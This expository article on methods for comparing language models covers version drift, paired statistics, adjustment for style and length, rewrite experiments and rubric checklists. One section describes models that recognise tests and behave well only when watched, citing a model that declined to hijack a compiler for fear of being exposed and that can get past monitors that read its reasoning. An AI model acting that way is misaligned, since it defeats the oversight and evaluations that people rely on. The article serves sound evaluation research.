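Repeated runs also show how much a score varies by chance. ARC Prize publishes a single run rather than an average, which is understandable given the cost. (Its policy caps a run at $10,000, though every Astra entry in the table above cost more than $17,000.) Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether Astra plays better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), or whether the difference is due to chance.

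Companies change their models while keeping the name, so the date of a test matters. Michaelov and colleagues count three versions of GPT-4o, and cite a test in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. A tester who runs Model A in March and Model B in June may be comparing Model B with a version of Model A that no longer exists. It is safer to run both models over the same days, alternating between them, and to record the exact versions.

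Choosing the versions before seeing results also helps. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, from October 2026, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's safety report compared its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always won. The tested version should also be one that people can use. After Astra's launch, OpenAI raised Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

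### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Even with every setting fixed, a different set of prompts would have given different scores. The standard error estimates how far a result would typically move for that reason. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Model A gets 700 right and Model B gets 660:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 610 | 90 |
| A wrong | 50 | 250 |

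A tester who ignores the table and treats the two scores as independent samples adds their variances:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) = 0.0208

The standard error of the 4-point gap is 2.08 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from −0.1 to 8.1 points. It includes zero, so the tester can't rule out that the models are equally good.

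But the models answered the same prompts, and the tester can compare them one prompt at a time. Each prompt scores +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (90 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.04, the same gap as before. The average of the squared scores is 140 / 1,000 = 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.1384, and

paired standard error = √(0.1384 / 1,000) = 0.0118

The interval now runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points and excludes zero. To get the same precision from two separate sets of prompts, the tester would need about 3,100 prompts for each model.

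Pairing helps because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally, as a gain in precision that costs nothing. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two models succeed and fail together. Here it is 0.61 − 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.148, and subtracting it twice removes about two thirds of the variance. If the models' successes were unrelated, pairing would not change the variance.

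The method is decades old in other sciences, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought it to language models. Later work has mostly dealt with ways testers still underestimate their error. The most common is counting repeated answers as new evidence. Suppose the 1,000 prompts above were really 100 prompts, each given to both models ten times with the same outcome every time. The tester would have only 100 separate pieces of evidence, the paired standard error would be 3.72 points instead of 1.18, and the confidence interval for the gap would include zero. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, repeats the warning in Miller's paper that correctly calculated standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats several wordings of one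 question as a single unit. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical reported errors are 40 to 60% too small.

Comparing more models also makes false differences more likely. Six models make fifteen pairs, and if the fifteen tests were independent and all six models equally good, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the 95% level would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired calculation to any number of models and applies it to six, using 1,497 shared exam questions in 14 subjects. It concludes that a ranking claim needs both the pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

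*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses a check that any tester could copy. It runs the comparison on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the procedure finds a clear winner, it has a fault. The check won't catch every fault. If a harness handicaps Model B on every prompt, the measured difference will be wrong even though its paired standard error is small.

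### Hidden parts and self-selected users

Companies often sell access to a model bundled with other software. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the interface may hide filters, web search, stored facts about the user, or several models. A tester who sees only the final text can't tell which part produced it. Even when customers can set the temperature, the output isn't fully repeatable. The paper concludes that closed models can be reliably compared "only in principle", and that models anyone can download and run don't have this problem.

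That seems too strict for some purposes. A buyer gets the filters and the hidden prompt along with the model, so a comparison for buyers should include them. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this: if companies kept versions stable, testers could compare closed products as whole products, without claiming to know why one did better. Such a comparison wouldn't support claims about the underlying model, or about the training method that supposedly made it better. Companies could help by letting customers name an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did both and gave assurances about it.

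Records of everyday use have another weakness, because people choose their own model. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to get a fair comparison from three sources: the large log of everyday use, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that runs each model again on stored prompts. The simulator shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how people in general rate answers of that kind. Together they give

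value of a model on a prompt = average rating, in the experiment, of the answers the model writes to that prompt

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary, and people in the experiment rate short summaries 0.6 and long ones 0.8. If Model A writes a short summary in 70% of the simulator's reruns, its value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. If Model B writes a short summary in 20% of them, its value is 0.76. Model A might still have the higher average in the log, since its users are the people who like short summaries.

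This result doesn't require the log, which can only make the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tried six ways of using it, and none was best throughout. Their proof assumes that the simulator reproduces what the model would have written in use, that the experiment contains ratings of similar answers, and that the experiment's prompts are typical of the population in the claim. The most restrictive assumption is that a user's unrecorded traits affect the rating but not the answer. This is plausible for a single question, but in a long conversation an impatient user writes different follow-up messages, which change the later answers, so the method no longer applies.

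### Models that recognise a test

Two models can get the same prompt, on the same day and in the same harness, and still be in different situations if only one of them recognises the prompt as a test. This matters most for claims about safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each misbehave in 4% of ordinary tasks and always behave well when they recognise a test. If Model A recognises 80% of the test tasks and Model B recognises 20%, Model A will misbehave in 0.8% of its test runs and Model B in 3.2%. Model A will look four times safer, even though both misbehave equally often in ordinary use.

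Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, according to thezvi, who finds mixed evidence on how much this affects its results. In a passage he quotes from its reasoning, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon did behave well, but its stated reason would not apply if there were no sign of researchers.

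If testers throw out the runs in which a model mentions a test, the comparison is still unequal, because each model is left with a different set of prompts, probably more realistic ones for the model that is better at spotting tests. Keeping only the prompts that neither model remarked on is fairer, but it still relies on the models writing down what they notice, and Argon can often get past monitors that read its reasoning. A better approach is to make the prompts resemble real use and to report how often each model recognizes a test alongside its score.

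Developers that compare their own models with a competitor's also know their own models better. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts, so any ranking on those tests depended heavily on how refusals are scored.

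## Separating the trait from length and style

Even when two models get the same prompts on the same harness, their answers differ in length and style. An answer may win because it is more accurate, or just because it is longer and has bold headings and a cheerful first line. Testers can separate these explanations by collecting verdicts on the answers as written and adjusting for length and style afterwards, or by rewriting answers to change one property and checking whether the verdict changes.

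### Adding style to the ranking formula

Adjusting afterwards is cheap because it needs no new votes. Li and colleagues did it for Chatbot Arena by adding a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *g* × *z*)))

*z* = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

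Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, as before, and *g* measures how much length sways the voters. *g* is the same for every model, and the fit estimates it along with the strengths. When two answers are equally long, *z* is zero and the length term vanishes, so the adjusted strengths alone predict which model would win.

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes *z* depend on the relative difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a *z* of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens, which also differ by 20, have a *z* of 0.33.

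Suppose Model A beats Model B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 0.405, and its answers are twice as long. Then *z* = (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.333. If the votes give *g* = 1.2 (an invented figure), length accounts for 1.2 × 0.333 = 0.4 of the lead. The remaining 0.005 corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%, so at equal length the two models practically tie. If *g* were 0.6, length would account for only about half the lead, and Model A would win 55% of votes at equal length.

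The estimate of *g* comes mostly from prompts on which the length gap between the same two models was unusually large or small. If Model A does better against Model B when its answer is longer than usual, *g* goes up, whether voters liked the extra words or something else that came with them.

LMSYS (2024) published rankings in August that controlled for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Users had been asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

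### Tone, emoji and position on the screen

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the formula. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and then estimated these coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
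| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |

Chen and colleagues don't give the features' units, so a reader can't convert the figure for length, 0.2381, into a win rate for an answer twice as long. If the features are on a common scale, length matters about eight times as much as headers or a very positive tone, and emoji hardly matter. The adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for lively answers, and raised that of Claude 3.7, which is more subdued.

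The unadjusted win rates show a problem with having one coefficient for each tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second result comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult. A single coefficient averages over those prompts and the ones where an insult would be unwelcome, so it describes neither kind well.

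The site, now called Arena, has since varied its adjustments by setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena returned the leaderboard for models with web search to the plain Bradley-Terry formula by default, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ongoing conversations. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

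The term for screen position is easier to defend than the one for length. Models don't choose which side of the screen their answers appear on, so position is a confounder, and removing its effect can't remove any quality. The company term is less clear-cut, because a model may continue a conversation better when another model from the same company wrote the first half. Readers who disagree with such choices can try others, since the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, according to Arena's April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

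### AlpacaEval and Showdown

Other rankings use the same idea with different details.

| | Arena (2024) | AlpacaEval | Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Visitors to the website | GPT-4 Turbo | Users of Scale AI's chat app |
| Adjusts for | Length, headers, bold, lists | Length | Length, Markdown formatting, loading time |
| Length gap | Divided by the sum of the lengths | Divided by its standard deviation, then flattened | Difference in tokens |
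| Length coefficient | Shared by all models | Separate for each model | Shared by all models |

AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits a formula with terms for the model, the length gap and the instruction's difficulty, then sets the length term to zero. The length term uses a tanh curve, which flattens out, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra words barely change the formula's prediction.

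To test the method, the researchers asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After adjustment, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. Either the formula removed only part of the effect of length, or the detailed answers contained more of what the judge selected for.

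The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which is modest support for the adjustment. The comparison covered 38 models, and the gain had a p-value of 0.07, so it might be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's voters also favored long answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias.

Adjusted scores can be gamed as well. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula attributed the losses to the short length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. The adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

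Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons that interrupt people's ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. This adjustment may well be too large. Thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so some of the preference that the formula attributes to loading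 time is probably due to the reasoning that caused the delay.

### When length carries substance

Length has the same problem. A worked solution to a physics question is longer than a bare number, and often better because it shows the working. Li and colleagues say their analysis doesn't account for features that may raise both length and quality, such as step-by-step explanation.

Statisticians call the resulting error *omitted-variable bias*. It is easiest to derive for ratings on a linear scale. Suppose that judges' ratings depend on which model wrote the answer, how long it is and how complete it is:

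rating = *m* × model + *g* × length + *h* × completeness + noise

"Model" is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, and the formula leaves out the constant. Completeness itself varies with the model and with length:

completeness = *d* × model + *k* × length + rest

Here *d* is how much more complete Model A's answers are than Model B's at the same length, and *k* is how much completeness comes with each unit of length. The "rest" is whatever neither of them predicts. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

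rating = (*m* + *hd*) × model + (*g* + *hk*) × length + (*h* × rest + noise)

The last bracket is unrelated to the model and to length. A tester who hasn't measured completeness and fits a formula with only the model and length will therefore estimate Model A's lead as *m* + *hd* and the effect of length as *g* + *hk*. The extra terms, *hd* and *hk*, come from completeness.

In an extreme case, judges don't care about length at all (*g* = 0), but they add half a point for each point of completeness (*h* = 0.5), and every extra 100 words brings 0.4 points of completeness (*k* = 0.4). At equal length, the two models are equally good (*m* = *d* = 0). The tester will find that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points to the score and may conclude that the judges are biased towards long answers. If Model A's answers are 200 words longer on average, adjusting for length removes its entire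 0.4-point lead.

The zero is correct as an effect at fixed length, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two models are equally helpful. Model A's users get more complete answers, and that is the only reason they rate them higher. The tester has to measure completeness to avoid this mistake. A formula that includes completeness would give length a coefficient of zero and show that Model A's lead came from completeness.

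When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of their formula, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419. Cheerful answers were presumably also longer or better formatted, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length or formatting.

For votes, the derivation is only approximate because the formula is logistic. An omitted dimension that favours neither model on average does not distort the estimated lead in the linear case, because *d* is then zero, but it can in the logistic case. Suppose Model A leads by 1 when the answers are equally warm, but warmth adds 2 to its lead on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. Model A wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A plain Bradley-Terry fit turns 61% into a lead of 0.45, less than half the true lead of 1.

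This happens because the formula's curve flattens as win rates approach 0 or 100%. Between about 30% and 70%, the curve is close to a straight line, so the linear result is reasonably accurate.

### How strong an omitted dimension must be

A tester can compute how large the bias from an unmeasured dimension would have to be to overturn a result, even without being able to compute the bias itself. Suppose 1,000 ratings, half for each model, give Model A a lead of 0.4 points after adjustment for length, with a standard error of 0.1. A critic says Model A wins by flattery. In the notation above, flattery accounts for the whole lead if *hd* = 0.4. If each extra grade of flattery earned half a point, Model A's answers would have to be 0.8 grades more flattering than Model B's at the same length.

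People rarely know the right units for flattery. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by working with shares of variation:

largest bias = standard error × √( *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *df* / (1 − *R*₂) )

*R*₁ is the share of the remaining variation in ratings that the omitted dimension explains, once the formula has accounted for the model and length. *R*₂ is the same kind of share for the model, once the formula has accounted for length. It roughly measures how well someone who knows an answer's length could use the omitted dimension to guess which model wrote it. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of ratings minus the number of estimated coefficients, here 1,000 − 3 = 997.

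If the two shares are equal, each has to reach 11.9% for the bias to equal the lead:

0.1 × √( 0.119 × 0.119 × 997 / 0.881 ) = 0.4

Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure the *robustness value*. An omitted dimension that explains less than 11.9% of both can't reduce the lead to zero.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because language models often have a recognisable manner, which makes *R*₂ large. If flattery explains half of the variation in which model wrote the answer, it needs to explain only 1.6% of the variation in ratings to erase the lead. More data doesn't help. With 100,000 ratings, the standard error would fall to about 0.01, but the robustness value would still be 11.9% because the larger *df* cancels the smaller standard error.

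To judge whether 11.9% is a lot, the tester can compare it with a dimension they did measure. Suppose that length explains 5% of the variation in ratings and 10% of the variation in which model wrote the answer. A new dimension with those shares could produce a bias of

0.1 × √( 0.05 × 0.10 × 997 / 0.90 ) = 0.24

The lead would drop from 0.4 to 0.16. The tester could then report that another dimension as strong as length would not overturn the result by itself. The calculation can't show whether such a dimension exists. With pairwise votes, the tester can get a rough estimate by applying the same method to a linear fit of wins and losses.

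### Rewriting one property at a time

Alternatively, a tester can change the answers themselves. To see how warmth affects judges, the tester can have a language model rewrite an answer to be warmer without changing anything else, then show judges both versions. The topic and facts should stay the same, so the tester doesn't have to list everything that tends to vary with warmth. However, language models also make changes they weren't asked to make.

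In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. A *reward model*, which developers use in training to score answers in place of human judges, then rated every version. The researchers knew roughly what the right answer was, because the first letter of a review should have almost no effect on its score.

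GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked when it rewrote the text. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after rewriting. The whole two-point difference came from the spelling, but someone comparing the two versions could wrongly attribute the lower score to the opening vowel.

The remedy in Reber and colleagues is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites:

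effect of the property = average of (score of the rewrite with the property − score of the rewrite without it)

The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again and had no typos. It also scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was zero. As the researchers added more typos to the vowel reviews, the estimates from single rewrites and from the unrewritten reviews moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

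Reber and colleagues' proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so it has to fix typos as often when it adds the property as when it removes it. Those changes must also add the same amount to the score whether or not the property is present. Reber and colleagues describe these as sufficient conditions, meant to show that the method can work at all, and they advise people to read and check the rewrites.

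Length probably breaks the first assumption. Shortening an answer loses details, and the rewriter has only the short version to work from when it lengthens the answer again. It has to pad the answer or invent new details, so the second rewrite is as long as the original but may contain less information. The comparison then measures something closer to the effect of padding than of a full explanation.

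Across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found a much larger effect of length when they simply compared long answers with short ones than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of the simpler comparison. If their long rewrites were padded, the result fits the idea that reward models mainly give higher scores to what long answers usually contain. The result covers only reward models, and human judges may react differently.

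### The plain paraphrase as a baseline

Many testers will want a single rewrite, for instance to see whether a warmer tone would win more votes. The right comparison is then between the warm rewrite and a plain paraphrase, made by asking the same rewriter to reword the answer without changing its meaning or tone.

Suppose that judges give the original answer 6.0, the plain paraphrase 6.5 and the warm rewrite 6.8 (these scores are also invented). Warmth then adds 0.3 points, the difference between the warm rewrite and the paraphrase. Comparing the warm rewrite with the original would give 0.8, because that difference includes the 0.5 points that rewording alone added, perhaps by fixing some grammar or by using prose the judges like. The paraphrase serves the same purpose as the placebo in a drug trial, which ensures that the two groups differ only in the ingredient under study.

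The paraphrase must also change the answer as much as the rewrite does. If the rewriter changes three words to paraphrase an answer but half the sentences to make it warmer, the two versions differ in how heavily they were edited as well as in warmth. Testers can check this by counting the words changed in each version. They should also compare the facts in the two versions, since a rewriter that adds sympathy may drop a number to make room for it.

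Removing a feature avoids some of these problems, because it needs less rewording. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a feature, such as bold text, from answers that contained it and asked automated judges to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would pick the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative tone |
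|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favored every formatting feature tested. FsfairX, a reward model, strongly favored bold text but favored responses without emoji. Other researchers had trained OffsetBias from FsfairX to remove several known biases. OffsetBias has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists, so correcting a judge for some biases doesn't guarantee that the others shrink.

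The figures for bold text are the most convincing, because removing bold doesn't change any of the words. Removing a link takes away a source the reader could check, so a judge may be right to prefer the version with the link.

The same paper's evidence on people is weaker, because it comes from comparing the answers people preferred with those they rejected. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of the rejected ones. For GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences for such features are typically stronger than people's. But both sets of figures mix the effect of bold text with the effect of whatever else those answers had in common, and the two sets of answers came from different models and prompts.

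### Asking a model for a different style

A tester can also ask the model for a new answer in the desired style instead of rewriting the existing one. This is convenient, but the request can change much more than the style.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked out 12 style words that developers often put in prompts, including "concise", "friendly" and "expert". They prompted three models with each word in turn, and had another model, Qwen3-8B, compare the answers with answers to a neutral prompt on all 12 qualities. When the prompt asked for concision, Qwen3-8B judged the answer more expert than the neutral one in only 25.6% of comparisons, and more helpful in 23.2%. Asking for efficiency also shortened the answers, but the rates were higher, at 37.8% for expertise and 33.8% for helpfulness.

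Asking Llama 3 to be both concise and expert made its answers more expert but no more concise. When the prompt asked only for concision, its answers beat the neutral ones on concision 81% of the time and on expertise 28% of the time. When the prompt asked for both, they won on expertise 71% of the time and on concision 48% of the time.

These results come from newly written answers, so they don't show what brevity does when the content stays the same. The models may have left out useful material, or the judge may rate longer answers as more expert. Cho and colleagues don't separate the two explanations, and they used a single small model as the judge. Still, their result suggests that equalising length by asking only Model A to write less may remove some of its expertise along with the extra words, which would give Model B an unfair advantage. Giving both models the same word limit is fairer,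 though it may still hurt one more than the other.

### Rankings that match accuracy anyway

There is much evidence that judges respond to style, so rankings based on their verdicts might be poor guides to accuracy. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five sets of questions with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers, and showed pairs of answers to a judge model that didn't have the answer key. The judge picked the answer it was more confident was correct. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn these choices into a ranking, then compared it with the ranking by actual accuracy.

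The paper's abstract gives a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. The detailed results support that for four of the five sets, on which between 6% and 9% of model pairs came out in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, 20% did. SimpleQA is a set of obscure factual questions, and the main judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answers only 4.9% of them correctly. When the same judge marked each SimpleQA answer right or wrong separately, 38% of model pairs came out in the wrong order, so comparing answers in pairs ranked the models more accurately.

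Adjusting for length and formatting, as Li and colleagues do, barely changed these rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so neither could win on correctness. Even in those pairs, the model with the higher overall accuracy tended to win.

Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a fault they call *echo*, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. They added echo to answers that didn't have it. When neither answer had echo, the judge preferred the first one 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the first answer had echo and rose to 81% when the second did. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Models that echo also tend to be less accurate, so marking down echo happened to improve the judge's ranking.

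This complicates the case for adjustment, because a feature that looks like style can also carry information about quality, and a formula that removes the feature's effect removes that information too. The experiment also shows that a judge with a strong style preference can set that preference aside when one answer is plainly better on what the judge was asked to assess.

The result doesn't show that style is harmless in a ranking such as Arena's. Remeli and Hardt told their judges to look for the correct answer, while Arena's voters choose whichever answer they prefer, often on prompts that have no correct answer. All the judges were models, and the rankings produced by two from other developers, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, matched the accuracy rankings less closely. Remeli and Hardt also didn't test models optimised to win comparisons.

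The correlation is also weak evidence about any single pair of close rivals. The models ranged from very small ones to Claude Opus 4, and models that differ greatly in ability are easy to rank correctly. The researchers also dropped models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Restoring the dropped models for one set of questions lowered the agreement only slightly, but a ranking of 41 models can be right about most pairs and wrong about the two a buyer is choosing between.

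For questions with an answer key, the buyer can compare models by counting correct answers. A letter of condolence has no key, so the tester has to say which qualities matter and have judges score them.

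## Breaking a trait into a checklist

Researchers who want to score helpfulness usually list the qualities they think make an answer helpful, then have judges score each one. Their lists differ greatly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, rated about 37,000 answers on four attributes, and the chip company Nvidia released the rated answers for training models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, chose four other criteria for HUMAINE, a chat model ranking run by Prolific, which recruits people for studies. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench has a separate list for each of its 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

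| | HelpSteer | HUMAINE | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Correctness; coherence; complexity; verbosity | Core task performance and reasoning; communication style and presentation; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; trust, ethics and safety | Different for each conversation, plus some that many conversations share |
| Judge's task | Rate each from 0 to 4 | Pick a model, or a tie, on each | Decide whether the answer meets each |
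| Overall verdict | Separate rating of helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Separate choice of overall winner | None; a formula combines the criteria |

HealthBench's checklists vary widely in length. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The 3,474 graded summaries had 41,180 criteria in total, of which 35,028 applied to only one conversation. Each summary had between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12.

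An example from HelpSteer's guidelines for judges shows why scores on separate attributes can't simply be averaged into a score for helpfulness. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one answer copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 4 for coherence, 1 each for correctness, complexity and verbosity, and 0 for overall helpfulness. If a tester averaged the four attributes with equal weights, this useless answer would get 7 of 16 points, or 44%. The average is misleading partly because a higher rating for complexity or verbosity doesn't always mean a better answer.

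### The usual scoring formula

HealthBench avoids that problem by attaching points to each criterion. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the points are positive for things a good answer does and negative for things it should not do. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula:

score = total points of the criteria the answer meets / total of all the positive points

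Take a user who is allergic to penicillin and asks whether it is all right to take the amoxicillin a dentist has prescribed. The model answers, "No. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so don't take it." An invented checklist for this prompt might be:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to take amoxicillin | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that amoxicillin is a penicillin | +5 | Yes |
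| Tells the user to inform the dentist of the allergy | +6 | No |
| Lists signs of a reaction that need emergency care | +4 | No |
| Recommends a dose of another antibiotic | −8 | No |

The answer earns 15 of 25 possible points, or 60%. If it had also recommended a dose of another antibiotic, it would have lost 8 points and scored 28%.

Developers can use the same kind of sum as a reward when they train a model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) multiplies the answer's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. Each score may be a grade instead of a yes or no.

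### Writing the list

The first step is to define the trait, including what it excludes. If "helpful" means helpful to a patient at home, the checklist for the amoxicillin question is reasonable. A pharmacist asking the same question would not need the emergency signs.

Whoever writes the checklist then collects candidate criteria from experts, users and past failures. Experts know which omissions are dangerous. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, physicians wrote the specialised criteria using the details of the case, clinical guidelines and local practice. Users know what annoys or reassures them, though they may miss factual errors. In the pilot study for HUMAINE, 514 Americans tried six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing gifts, and rated the models on 30 scales.

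HelpSteer's attributes correspond to faults that Wang and colleagues had seen in models trained on an older dataset. Most of those models' answers were helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. A checklist based on observed faults is concrete, but it may miss faults that first appear in the next generation of models.

A checklist must not contain overlapping criteria, because they count the same thing twice. If someone added "Warns that amoxicillin could cause an allergic reaction" to the checklist above for 5 points, many judges would say that the answer already implied it and award the points. The score would rise from 60% to 67% although the answer had not changed.

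Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis to look for overlap. This method searches for a few underlying scores that could explain the correlations among many ratings. They had expected five groups of ratings, but they could not separate some of them in the data. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, although a true correlation can't exceed 1. They settled on four criteria, which cover 28 of the 30 original scales.

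This procedure removes overlap in people's ratings, but criteria that get similar ratings may still mean different things. Someone who likes a model may give it high marks for everything, and a model that completes tasks well usually also reasons well. If a new model completed tasks well by copying answers it did not understand, HUMAINE's merged criterion could not show the difference between its task completion and its reasoning.

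Each remaining criterion needs wording that a judge can check. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) instructs a language model to write criteria that allow a yes-or-no answer, fit the particular conversation and measure exactly one thing. It warns against criteria such as "response is accurate AND complete". HelpSteer's definition of correctness makes this mistake by requiring an answer to contain no errors and to cover everything the prompt asked for. Its lowest rating even includes answers that are irrelevant to the prompt. With so broad a definition, it is not surprising that correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in the follow-up dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), compared with 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity.

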